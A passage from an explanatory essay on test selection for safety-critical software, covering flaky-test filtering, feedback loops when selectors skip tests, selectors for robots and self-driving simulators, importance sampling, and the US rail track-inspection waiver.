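Even a full run gives a wrong recall figure if its test results are wrong, most often because of flaky tests. In its hidden full runs, Facebook ran each failing test up to ten times and counted the failure as real only if every attempt failed. By this standard, flaky failures outnumbered real ones by about four to one.

To find out how much this matters, Machalica and colleagues trained a second model on unfiltered results, which counted flaky failures as real. Running 15% of the tests, this model appeared to find about 90% of the failures, but it found only about 70% of the real ones. Without the filter, Facebook would have expected to miss about 10% of failing tests while actually missing about 30%.

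The extra 20 points come from flaky failures. With 100 real failures and 400 flaky ones, finding 90% overall means finding 450. Of those, 70 are real, so the model found 380 of the 400 flaky failures, or 95%. It was better at predicting flakiness than faults. It also found fewer real failures than the model trained on filtered results, whatever share of the tests it ran.

Jungwirth and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels more directly by flipping some training labels at random. With 10% flipped, the failure-trained model ordered tests significantly worse at BMW, Teamscale and GitLab. The model trained on which tests and code developers edit together was more robust, and at BMW it showed no significant decline even with 20% flipped.

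Filtering can also discard real faults. Suppose a timing fault makes a braking test fail nine times out of ten. After the first failure, the chance that all nine remaining attempts also fail is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so Facebook's rule would classify this fault as flaky 61% of the time. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (Berndt, Nochta and Bach, 2023) reports that SAP reruns a failing test three times and accepts it if any rerun passes. A fault that appears in half of all runs would escape that rule 87.5% of the time. Intermittent faults can still be dangerous, since brakes that fail to respond even one time in ten are unsafe. Mozilla warns engineers not to assume that an intermittent failure is harmless, because the change under test may have introduced it.

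Outages can also make sound tests look flaky. In July 2021, this happened to many of SAP HANA's tests when unrelated problems affected roughly 10% of its builds. Berndt and colleagues therefore dropped every build in which more than 1% of the tests failed. That filter suits a study of flakiness, but in an audit it could exclude a change that broke hundreds of tests.

A full run may not give a definite answer when the software contains machine-learning components. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* judges such systems on a limited number of random trials, and a result close to the pass mark can change from a pass to a failure when the trials are repeated. A company can at least calculate recall twice, with and without the failures it dismissed as flaky. If the two figures differ widely, it should examine the dismissed failures before quoting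 the higher figure.

### How skipping tests can distort the record

Selectors learn from past results, and once a selector is in use, it influences which results exist. Suppose the braking company can test only one of two modules after each change, and its selector always picks the one with the higher recorded failure rate. Both modules actually fail after 2% of changes. By chance, module A has failed three times and module B once in their first 100 runs each, so the selector picks A and keeps picking it after later changes.

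The table shows the expected record after another 1,000 changes. If the company leaves skipped tests blank, B's estimate stops changing. If it records them as "not failed", each one counts as a pass.

| | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Record at the start | 3 in 100 (3%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| 1,000 changes later, skips left blank | 23 in 1,100 (2.1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
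| 1,000 changes later, skips recorded as "not failed" | 23 in 1,100 (2.1%) | 1 in 1,100 (0.09%) |

About 20 of those changes broke something in module B, and neither version of the record includes those failures. The version that counts skips as passes is worse because it looks like strong evidence that B is safe. If skips were left blank, the selector would return to B if A's recorded failure rate fell below 1%. If skips count as passes, A's rate would have to fall below 0.09%, and that threshold drops further with every skip.

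The second kind of record is easy to create by accident. According to Jungwirth and colleagues, selectors trained on failures usually learn from two labels, "failed" and "not-failed", and the second covers both passed and skipped tests. Their own study used failures that later validation runs had confirmed, so this labelling doesn't mean that the loop affected their results. Mozilla's model also has two labels, FAIL and NOT FAIL, though its engineers treat missing results as a separate problem and backfill some of them. Features can have the same defect. A test that hasn't run for 56 days has no failure rate for that period, and if the software records the missing rate as zero, the test looks perfectly reliable.

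The mathematics of such loops comes from research on policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two areas as an urn of red and black balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and visits the area that colour represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Each added ball makes the officer more likely to visit that area again and record more crime there.

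If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the visits, but the split settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a final split of 90 to 10 is as likely as an even one. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends almost all the time in the second area. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, one of two areas should have received 56.7% of visits based on the true rates, but the urn model ended up sending it 100%.

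Focusing on whatever has the higher rate is less of a mistake in software testing than in policing. If a company can run only one of two tests and only wants to find as many failures as possible, it should always run the one that fails 11% of the time. This does harm when the estimates are wrong, when the neglected test guards against something worse, or when its failure rate rises and nobody notices. Real selectors also use information that the urn model leaves out, such as which files a change touched, and that can bring a neglected test back to the top of the list.

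Independent information weakens the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues added crimes reported by residents, which reach the police whether or not an officer is present. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, their formula gives a share of about 60% for the Oakland areas, much closer to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas. The nearest equivalents in software are customer complaints and periodic runs of the full test suite. Full runs are better for brakes, because by the time a customer complains, vehicles with the fault are already on the road.

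None of the published accounts from Facebook, Google, Mozilla, BMW or T-Bank shows a deployed selector getting worse through this kind of loop. The harm is inferred from the mathematics and from simulations of policing. That inference is sound for a selector that learns only from the tests it chose, but these companies all had some test results that did not depend on the selector, such as those from nightly full runs at T-Bank. A company without such results would be more exposed and would also have no data with which to detect the harm. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) notes a similar obstacle in insurance, where using real data to compare ways of choosing claims to investigate would require a sample of claims that investigators had picked at random.

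### What it costs to keep looking

The easiest remedy is to record skipped tests as "not run" and calculate failure rates only from tests that ran. This stops skips from counting as passes, but B's estimate would stay at 1% unless the company sometimes ran B.

Ensign and colleagues correct for unequal attention by discarding some of the records. If officers visit one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the model discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. In their simulations, this made the urn model match the true crime rates. Inverse-probability weighting has the same effect without discarding data. If a test runs after 10% of changes, each failure counts as ten. Neither correction works for a test that never runs, because it has no results to keep or weight.

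*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* reports that insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can mislead them about what fraud looks like. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to how suspicious they look. Choosing tests this way would help module B, whose recorded rate is half that of A, but it would do little for the brake test, which would run 1/400 as often as the dashboard message test. Rare and dangerous faults need a guaranteed minimum amount of testing that does not depend on the score.

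The braking company could divide its 200 tests per change as follows:

- 140 tests with the highest scores
- 40 fixed tests that engineers choose for the severity of what they guard against, including the brake test
- 20 tests drawn at random from the remaining 820

The 40 fixed tests take 80 minutes per change and will nearly always pass, but they ensure that the brake test runs after every change, regardless of how the selector scores it.

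The random tests are a poor way to catch a fault as soon as it appears, because each of the 820 has only a 2.4% chance of being drawn for a given change. But a fault that gets into the shared code stays there until someone repairs it, so later draws can still find it. Each test is drawn on average once every 41 changes, which is less than a day at 20,000 changes a year. There is a 5% chance that a given test won't be drawn in 120 changes, or about two days. Each failure among the random tests also counts as 41 in the estimate of what the selector misses.

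The selector loses 60 places to the fixed and random tests. If earlier full runs show that the tests it ranked from 141st to 200th accounted for 3% of all failing tests, test recall drops by up to three percentage points, minus whatever the fixed and random tests catch. The company finds slightly fewer common faults on the first attempt, but it can measure what it misses.

A weekly full run takes much less machine time than either of these. Running 200 tests on each of about 385 changes a week takes roughly 2,570 machine hours. Running all 1,000 tests once adds 33 hours, or 1.3%, and fits into a weekend. If a test fails, engineers can rerun it on the version halfway through the week, then halfway through whichever half contains the fault, and so on. This finds the responsible change among 385 in at most nine runs, or 18 minutes, provided the test isn't flaky. The drawback is that a fault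 can be almost a week old when the full run finds it.

Mozilla's engineers already ran all the tests on certain versions, which they called backstops. To replace some of these full runs, they introduced a smaller "half" backstop, in which the selector uses a lower threshold and picks at most half of the tests. According to Mozilla's record of the change, they expected it to catch almost all regressions. But the same model chooses the tests, so any test it wrongly scores near zero will be missing from the half backstop too. Half backstops can therefore reduce the number of full runs but can't replace them all.

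The way a company scores this trade-off can lead it to miss more regressions. Mozilla ran about a dozen alternative selectors in the background, recorded what each would have chosen, and compared them by the share of regressions caught divided by the machine hours used. By that measure, a selector that catches 50% in one hour beats one that catches 95% in two. This worked for Mozilla's integration branch, where engineers explicitly accepted a lower detection rate, because they ran everything before changes moved on. The braking company would be safer setting a minimum recall first, then minimising machine hours, and releasing software only from versions that have passed a full run.

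## What has been tried in vehicles, robots and neural networks?

Tests of cars and robots are slow, so skipping some of them saves more time than it does in ordinary software, but it is harder to tell which tests a change affects. Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 122 studies relevant to systems that use the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots. They point out that a small edit can affect a robot's perception, planning and control. Facebook's measure of distance between a test and the changed file would therefore be less informative in a robot. They call the area largely unexplored, and 88 of the 122 studies concern traditional software.

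### Industrial robots and car control units

In *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration*, Spieker, Gotlieb and colleagues (2017) trained a test selector, Retecs, on test results from Google and from ABB Robotics, which makes industrial robots. Retecs uses only how long each test takes, when it last ran and how its last four runs ended. It gives every test a priority, and the highest-priority tests run until they have used half the time of a full run. Retecs then adjusts its priorities using a reward, a number that measures how good the choice was.

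Spieker and colleagues tried the obvious reward, the number of failures found, and gave it to every test, including the skipped ones. Suppose the braking company's 200 selected tests produce four failures. All 1,000 tests then earn a reward of four, so Retecs gets credit for ranking the brake test low even on a night when that test would have failed. Giving one point to each test that ran and failed, and nothing to the rest, worked better. Spieker and colleagues also tried deducting points from passing tests that ran ahead of failing ones. No reward ever fell below zero. Ideally, Retecs would lose points for skipping a test that would have failed, but in live use nobody knows which tests those are.

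Retecs needed about 60 rounds of testing, or two months at one round a day, to do about as well as simple methods such as running recently failed tests first. It learned more slowly when there was less time for testing, because it got feedback from fewer tests.

Spieker and colleagues could count missed failures because they replayed old logs, which include results for tests that Retecs would have skipped. They scored each order with a version of APFD that also penalises missed failures. If two of ten tests would fail and there is time to run five, running both failing tests first scores 0.80, while running one first and skipping the other scores 0.35.

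Alagöz, Hoiss and German (2018), in *Improving System Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Systems using Machine Learning Optimization Techniques*, set an explicit limit on missed failures. They used data from a German carmaker's control unit that helps protect passengers and other road users. Engineers test the unit on a bench that feeds it simulated signals, without access to its code or a list of changes. Up to 80% of the failures in such tests have not occurred before, so past failures are a poor guide. A standard linear classifier and a deep neural network both found none of the failures, even in the data used to train them.

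Their own method learns during the test session. It begins by running every test and groups together tests with the same history and similar features, such as the function they check. When it has enough results to estimate how often each group fails, it starts to skip tests, within this limit:

expected missed failures ÷ (expected missed failures + failures found) ≤ 1%

If the session has found 99 failures, the method can keep skipping tests until the expected number of missed failures reaches one. Skipping a risky test adds more to that number than skipping a safe one. One version of the method can go back and run a risky test it had skipped, so that it can skip several safer ones instead. This version ran 23% of the passing tests, compared with 74% for a version that never went back.

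In every replay, the method missed either at most 1% of the failures or at most one failure. In a session with only 20 failures, one miss is 5% of them. The limit also depends on the method's own estimates. If every test run so far in a group has passed, the group's estimated failure rate is zero, and skipping the rest seems to carry no risk, even if the brake test is among them. Alagöz and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a minimum precision before any skipping starts. They also justify skipping partly on the grounds that one failure already rules out a release and that a final release test follows the repairs.

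### Self-driving cars in simulators

In a typical simulated lane-keeping test, a program generates a road, a virtual car drives along it, and the test fails if the car leaves its lane. *Cost-effective Simulation-based Test Selection in Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) presents SDC-Scissor, which predicts the result from 16 features of the road, such as its length and its sharpest turn. Engineers then simulate only the roads that SDC-Scissor labels unsafe.

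Test recall ranged from 30.5% to 100% across 22,652 tests, depending on the model, the way of generating roads and whether the virtual driver was cautious, moderate or reckless. The model that reached 100% labelled nearly every road unsafe, so it saved almost no time. The paper's best F1 score, 96%, came from a set of roads on which the reckless driver failed 96% of the tests, but labelling every one of those roads unsafe would have scored about 98%. The results for the moderate driver are more informative because that driver failed only 45% of the tests on similar roads. The best model found 65% of those failures, and 78% of the tests it picked did fail. The developers found that a model trained on one driving program's results did worse on another's, so a company might need new training data after a major change to its driving software.

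*Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2023) presents SDC-Prioritizer, a tool that schedules quick tests and roads that differ from one another early. It finds a good order with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best orders so far. The tool does not try to predict failures and uses no past results, so gaps in the failure record cannot distort the order. It found failures in 25.5% less time than random order, but in only 3% less time than a simpler rule that picks tests one at a time.

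Competitions have since made it easier to compare tools. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five selectors on 36 sets of lane-keeping tests, 32,580 tests in all, whose results were already known. One measure was precision, the share of selected tests that fail. The best tool, ITS4SDC, reached 80%, compared with 38% for random choice.

The competition's six measures did not include test recall, but the published averages allow a rough estimate of it. Each tool chose from about 181 tests per set, about 69 of which would have failed.

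| Tool | Tests picked per set | Precision | Failures found (estimate) | Test recall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 55 | 80% |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74% | 10 | 15% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 39 | 56% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 25 | 36% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 32 | 46% |
| Random choice | 88 | 38% | 33 | 49% |

DRVN Tool had the second-highest precision but missed about 85% of the failures. It achieved this precision by picking very few tests, which wastes little simulation time but is a poor strategy when a missed failure is dangerous.

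In 2026 the organisers of the ICST and SBFT competitions changed the task from selecting tests to prioritising them (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026, *ICST Tool Competition 2026*; Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). Some entrants still predicted failures from the shape of the road. *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026) used the road's curvature, angles and length. *EagleSemble at the ICST 2026 Tool Competition* (Aquilino, Ritacco and Riccio, 2026) used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

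Carmakers also have to test updates sent wirelessly to cars already on the road. Owners can decline an update, so the number of software combinations grows quickly. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes General Motors staff, describes a tool for this problem called CRISP. It ranks tests by how close each came to failing before the update, and it is not a trained model. Suppose a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and it came within 21 metres in one passing test and 60 metres in another. CRISP runs the 21-metre test first. A test that has never failed can therefore top the list, whereas DANTE's formula would give it a score of zero.

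Bombarda and colleagues tried CRISP on 224 simulated tests of cruise control and lane keeping in seven types of vehicle. All the tests passed before the updates. Over five updates, CRISP's order had an average APFD of 0.74, compared with 0.49 for random order.

CRISP can also skip tests. When several vehicles have similar margins in the same scenario, it tests only the vehicle closest to failing and applies the result to the others. At the setting that skipped the most tests, it missed 0%, 4%, 15%, 18% or 68% of the failing tests, depending on the update. The 68% followed a lane-keeping update where the vehicles differed too much for one to represent the rest. These figures may understate the losses, because Bombarda and colleagues count a skipped failing test as found if the vehicle tested instead also failed. A stricter setting missed no failures in the cruise-control updates, but engineers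 would have to know in advance which setting an update needs.

### Learned stand-ins for simulators

SDC-Scissor replaces a slow simulation with a quick prediction. Engineers call a learned model that does this a *surrogate*. They can use one to search far more scenarios than they could simulate.

Suppose the braking company has 100,000 scenarios that differ in weather, speed and traffic. Each takes five minutes to simulate, so running them all would take about 8,300 machine hours. The company instead simulates 500 at random, trains a model on the results, and then simulates the 2,000 scenarios that the model rates most dangerous. It adds the new results to the training data and repeats the process. Each round takes about a week on one machine.

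Now suppose the brakes fail whenever low sun coincides with a wet road, which happens in 100 of the scenarios. There is a 61% chance that none of these is among the first 500. The model would then have no example of the fault, and it could rate all 100 safe because low sun and wet roads are each harmless on their own. Further rounds would be unlikely to correct the mistake, because all the new results come from scenarios that the model already rates as dangerous. This is the same feedback loop as with skipped tests.

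Testing a sample of the scenarios rated safe could reveal the fault. But a company also needs to know how often its cars will fail on real roads, and it cannot estimate that rate directly from scenarios it chose for being dangerous.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes it possible to simulate dangerous scenarios much more often than they occur and still estimate the true failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on an ordinary trip, and q(x) the probability of drawing it for a simulated trip. Each failure then counts as

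p(x) ÷ q(x)

instead of one. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of simulated trips gives the estimated failure rate. The inverse-probability weighting described earlier for skipped tests works in the same way.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, and the company includes this scenario in one simulated trip in ten. Each simulated collision gets a weight of 1/10,000 ÷ 1/10, or 1/1,000. In 1,000 simulated trips, about 100 will include the scenario. If the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of those, the weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 trips gives one collision in 50,000 trips. With ordinary random sampling, the company would need about a million simulated trips to see 20 collisions.

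A learned model can set q(x), and the estimate will still be right on average even if the model misjudges which scenarios are dangerous, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible. The corrections for skipped tests also require this. The stand-in in the previous example does not meet this requirement because scenarios it rates safe are never simulated.

A tiny q(x) meets the condition but helps little in practice. If the low-sun failure occurs on one real trip in 1,000 but the company draws it on only one simulated trip in a million, then 1,000 simulated trips have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The company can reduce this risk by drawing a tenth of its simulated trips at their natural frequencies. Out of 30,000 simulated trips, about 3,000 would then be drawn this way, giving a 95% chance of including the low-sun failure at least once.

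In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this approach to a real car in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car being tested. Most driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and trained the simulated drivers on the critical ones. The car drove on physical test tracks amid simulated traffic, and the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic.

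The result still depends on knowing p(x), which has to come from records of ordinary driving. If the records contain only half the true number of pedestrians stepping out, the estimated collision rate for that scenario will also be half what it should be.

### Choosing inputs for a neural network

When the system being tested is itself a neural network, checking the result of a test often takes much more work than running it. The braking company's network can classify a million camera images quickly, but a person has to look at each image to judge whether the network was right. Researchers therefore try to have people first check the images that the network probably got wrong.

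DeepGini, a widely used method from 2020, does this by measuring how uncertain the network is. Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, give its formula as

DeepGini score = 1 − Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the probability that the network assigns to each possible answer c. If the network gives a 55% chance that an image shows a pedestrian and a 45% chance that it doesn't, the score is 1 − (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 0.50, the highest possible with two answers. If it gives a 98% chance that there is no pedestrian, the score is about 0.04. When there is in fact a pedestrian in the second image, the network has made a confident and dangerous mistake, and DeepGini puts it near the end of the queue.

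In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning* (2022), Weiss and Tonella repeated the evaluation of DeepGini using 32,200 trained models. They confirmed that DeepGini did better than more elaborate methods, but found that ranking images by the probability of the network's top answer worked just as well. That simpler method would also put an image that the network confidently misclassifies near the end of the ranking.

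RiskBlend, which Srinivasan and Raphael introduced in August 2026, looks for a narrower kind of error, where an updated model gets an input wrong that the previous version got right. It compares the two versions' predictions and checks whether the answer has changed. It also measures how close each input is to known errors of this kind and how much the nearby training data have changed. Suppose the old network gave a 90% chance of a pedestrian in the image above and the new one gives 2%. RiskBlend would rank the image high because of the change, despite the new network's confidence. If both versions had confidently missed the pedestrian, there would be no change to detect.

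Srinivasan and Raphael compared the methods on four sets of records, covering bank marketing, incomes, hospital readmissions and credit card defaults. RiskBlend had a higher APFD than DeepGini in all 80 combinations of data, model and type of update. Its lead over the best competing method ranged from 0.003 to 0.317. For decision trees on the hospital data, DeepGini scored about 0.55, little better than random order, while RiskBlend scored about 0.82.

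The comparison favours RiskBlend because DeepGini uses only the new model's predictions and was not designed to find errors that an update introduces. The experiments used tabular data and no neural networks, so it is unclear whether RiskBlend would do as well on camera images. Srinivasan and Raphael say RiskBlend is less effective when errors introduced by an update are very rare, as they should be in a mature safety system.

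### From research data to certified products

Failures are far more common in most of these studies than in a product nearly ready for release. In the 2025 competition, 38% of the tests failed. The published averages imply that ITS4SDC found about 80% of the failing tests and wrongly selected about 12% of the passing ones. If it kept those rates on 100,000 tests of which only 100 would fail, it would select roughly 12,000 tests and find 80 of the failures. Its precision would drop from 80% to less than 1%. It would still avoid 88% of the simulations, but it would miss 20 failures.

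The simulated tests are also simpler than real driving. Birchler and colleagues list obstacles and weather as possible additions for later competitions, so the 2025 results don't measure whether a selector can find a failure caused by low sun or a pedestrian. A simulator can behave differently from a real car, so a selector trained on simulated failures may learn to find faults in the simulator.

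The ABB and German control-unit studies are closer to real products because they used industrial test results, but both measured misses by replaying past tests and treated all failures as equally serious. Alagöz and colleagues suggest giving the selector each function's safety integrity level, the car industry's rating of how much protection a function needs against dangerous faults, but they left it out of their case study.

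None of these studies reports a certified product whose maker skipped release tests because a trained model predicted they would pass. To do this, a manufacturer would need to measure, on its own product, how often the selector misses failures when they are as rare as they are near release. It would also need to complete any tool qualification its safety standard requires.

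## What happens when automated inspection replaces human inspection?

Some American railways now carry out fewer human safety inspections because a machine inspects the same track, a step that none of the carmakers or robot makers in those studies reported. On 5 December 2025 their regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, issued a five-year waiver from the rule that requires inspectors to look over busy main track twice a week, often from a truck fitted with rail wheels. The waiver allows them to inspect once a week if a track-geometry measuring system covers the track at least once a month.

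BNSF, one of the largest US railroads, mounts lasers and other sensors on locomotives to measure the distance between the rails, their relative height and their alignment, according to Trains' *BNSF rolls out locomotive-based track inspection system*. The system is a measuring instrument and need not involve a trained model, but it is relevant here because it displaces an inspection method that finds different faults.

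Railroads could always run the automated inspection instrument as often as they liked, and needed a waiver only to cut visual inspections (Stephens, 2025, *AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections*). So the fair comparison is between using the instrument with one visual inspection a week and using it with two.

### What the limits count

US track is graded in classes, each with its own top speed. A geometry defect is a measurement outside the limits for the track's class, so trains must slow to the speed of a lower class until workers repair it. A severe defect forces a drop of two classes or more. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), in its decision letter, allows at most 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe ones per 100 miles tested. A railroad that exceeds either limit must return to the old inspection frequency the following week and stay there until both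 rates are within the limits.

A qualified employee still reviews the data and can strike out errors, and someone must then measure each remaining defect on site. The railroad has to protect trains from a severe defect at once and from any other within 24 hours. Those deadlines start when the reviewer validates the reading, not when the instrument passes over the track. The letter requires only that the review be prompt.

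The railroads had asked for looser terms. Their trade association's *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025) proposed visual inspections twice a month, limits of 4.0 and 0.2, up to 72 hours to deal with an ordinary defect, and a return to the old frequency only after two bad months in a row.

The limits are stricter when a railroad divides its routes into smaller groups. BMWED, the track workers' union, reports that BNSF put about 23,900 miles of track into two groups and Union Pacific put about 2,200 miles into ten. An average BNSF group could have 11 severe defects in one monthly run and still comply, even if all 11 were on the same short stretch. In an average Union Pacific group of 220 miles, one severe defect exceeds the limit, at a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles. Large groups have a drawback, though, because a breach restores the old inspection frequency on every route in the group.

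A railroad could also lower its defect count without repairing anything. If it cut the speed limit just before the instrument ran, the same track would be judged by the looser standards of a lower class. To prevent this, the agency forbids railroads from lowering the limit before a run and raising it again afterwards without doing maintenance in between.

Both limits cover only geometry. The letter lists the measurements that count: gauge, profile, alignment, cross-level, warp and the speed limit on curves. Suppose 100 miles of track have one geometry defect and 50 places where the bolts are loose. The railroad's score would be 1.0, and it would stay 1.0 if the number of loose bolts doubled or if inspectors stopped finding them.

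The railroads reply that other faults eventually disturb the track's geometry. Norfolk Southern (2025) argues that rotten ties and a weakening track bed shift the rails by amounts the instrument can detect, and that ties take months or years to decay. This argument is persuasive for slow decay, but less so for a fault that can become dangerous between two monthly runs. For broken rails, the company relies on the signal system. During its 18-month pilot, required visual inspections found no broken rails, while signals found most of the few that occurred. Special inspections after storms and floods also continue under the waiver.

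### What still checks the instrument

The weekly visual inspection is the main protection against faults the instrument cannot measure. If such a fault appears at a random moment and the inspector notices it on the next visit, it goes unnoticed for an average of 1.75 days with two evenly spaced visits a week and 3.5 days with one. If the inspector notices it only half the time, the averages are 5.25 and 10.5 days. Either way, twice as many trains run over the fault when there is only one visit a week. Jared Cassity, safety director of a union that represents train crews, says the waiver makes a train crew twice as likely to discover a defect by rolling over it. That is roughly right for faults only a person can see, but not for geometry defects, which the instrument may find sooner.

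Railroads must also report every derailment on the affected track within 24 hours, whatever the damage, and analyse the cause if it was a track problem. These reports don't depend on what the instrument measures, but they come only after a derailment has happened.

The agency may run its own survey vehicles over the same routes and compare their readings with the railroad's, but the letter does not require it to. Such a survey can show that a railroad's laser is badly calibrated, but a second geometry reading does not detect loose bolts. The agency's human inspectors are a better check on those, and the agency can suspend the waiver if their findings differ markedly from the railroad's.

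The instrument has also begun to influence where people inspect. Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that special inspections guided by its readings grew by more than 1,000 miles between March and June. Sending inspectors to track with poor geometry is sensible, but their records will then fill with defects from those places, much as a test selector's records fill with failures of the tests it chooses most often. The weekly inspection limits this effect because it covers all the track, regardless of the instrument's readings.

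### What each side's numbers count

Tony Cardwell, president of the BMWED union, told Congress that the instrument can detect 26% of what a human inspector can (*Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell*, 2025). This is the union's best-known figure. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) has since reported the first results under the waiver. The table lists these figures beside the railroads' own.

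| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.08 falling to 0.24 | Gordon | Geometry defects per 100 miles on all the pilot routes, before and during the pilots |
| 0.11 falling to 0.02 | Norfolk Southern | Geometry defects per 100 miles in one pilot, with the instrument running throughout |
| 5 to 1 in favour of the instrument | Union Pacific | Geometry defects found by instrument and by eye |
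| 26% | Cardwell | Types of defect the instrument can detect, 6 out of 23 |
| 7.9 to 1 in favour of people | BMWED | Defects of every type found by people and by instrument in the first month |

The 92% drop, from 3.08 to 0.24, is good evidence that measuring track often and repairing the defects found improves its geometry, and the union doesn't dispute that. The drop is much weaker evidence that railroads can safely cut visual inspections. Some railroads measured track more often while cutting visual inspections, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Several others never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum during their pilots, according to the Federal Railroad Administration.

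Norfolk Southern's pilot was a better test. The company ran the instrument at least three times a month for 18 months on about 1,040 miles of track, while it cut visual inspections from twice a week to once a week and then to twice a month. Geometry defects became rarer at each step. But the rate might have fallen anyway as repairs accumulated, and the pilot had no similar stretch of track with unchanged inspections for comparison. The number of defects was also small. If the rates are per mile tested, three runs a month imply roughly ten defects in the first phase, four in the second and eight in the third.

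Norfolk Southern's best evidence about other faults is that the agency's own inspectors also found fewer visible defects as the pilot went on. The company acknowledges that these inspectors inspected less often and more slowly than its own staff. The result is encouraging, but the waiver requires only a third as many instrument runs as the pilot had.

Norfolk Southern also reports that the share of defects found in switches and crossings rose from 75% to 89%, and attributes the rise to inspectors having more time to examine them. The share would also rise if inspectors found fewer defects on ordinary track. For example, it would go from 75% to 89% if they still found 75 defects in switches and crossings but the number found elsewhere fell from 25 to 9.

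The union's 26% is the share of defect categories that the instrument can detect, so it would be the same whether geometry accounted for 90% of dangerous defects or 1%. BMWED nevertheless states on its website that the instrument can detect only 26% of all track-related defects, which is a different and unsupported claim. Twelve senators were more careful in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), noting that inspectors look for 17 other kinds of problem, including missing spikes and objects on the track.

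In the first month under the waiver, people found about 3,573 defects and the instrument found about 454. (The union's website gives figures for the two railroads involved that add up to only 3,170 and 247.) People inspected the track more often than the instrument did, and their count includes minor defects. Union Pacific says routine maintenance was enough for 96% of the defects its inspectors found on waiver routes. The other 4% needed more than that, and those defects matter most if inspections become rarer.

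Both sides can be right about how many defects each method finds, because Union Pacific counts only geometry defects and the union counts all defects. They can also both be right about derailments. The union reports three on Union Pacific's waiver routes in just over a month, while the company reports none caused by the track in over five months. For a count of zero, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about three track-caused derailments in that period, or roughly seven a year, so the company's record doesn't yet show that the risk is low. Union Pacific also says it inspects more often than the waiver requires, while the union says it has confirmation of a cut to weekly inspections. If the company is right, we can learn little from its record about the effect of fewer inspections.

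The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) compared human and instrument inspections with the actual condition of the track and found neither method clearly superior. Track inspectors and instrument operators covered the same routes on two railroads, and researchers checked the track on the ground. The instrument was better at detecting safety-critical geometry, while the inspectors were better across the broad range of conditions that needed maintenance. Overall sensitivity was the same. Both methods leaned towards reporting no defect, and both missed many defects. The study had only four participants per method in each field test, too few to give precise rates, but it measured misses directly. Both sides now count the defects each method found, and those counts leave out any that both methods missed.

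### The derailments near Altoona

Five Norfolk Southern trains derailed in or near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026. The first, in February, involved about 65 cars, according to Trains' *Norfolk Southern train derails near Horseshoe Curve* (2026). The others followed in March, August and October and on 1 December, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Railroad safety needs prioritizing* (2026).

The waiver has applied to this track since 2 August, so three of the five derailments happened under it. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror in October that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and used the instrument only to supplement them (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). The August and October derailments are therefore not evidence against the waiver, and neither is the December one unless the company changed its practice in November.

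The later derailments make it harder to argue that the old schedule was sufficient. In the Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026), the local congressman, John Joyce, asks why routine inspections had not identified the risk. If investigators trace any of these derailments to the track, two visual inspections a week will have missed the fault.

### How engineers measure missed flaws in materials

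Engineers who look for cracks inside metal have a more developed way of measuring what an inspection misses. Ultrasonic testing sends pulses of sound into a part and records the echoes, while radiography takes X-ray images of it. Inspectors use these methods on reactor vessels, pipe welds and aircraft engines. Increasingly, they use machine learning models to help read the results, for instance by clearing images that appear free of flaws so that a person examines only the rest.

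The usual measure is *probability of detection*, the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. To estimate it, engineers make specimens with known flaws, have inspectors or software examine them, and record each flaw as found or missed. They then fit a curve to the results, commonly of this form:

POD(*a*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*a*₅₀ ÷ *a*)^β)

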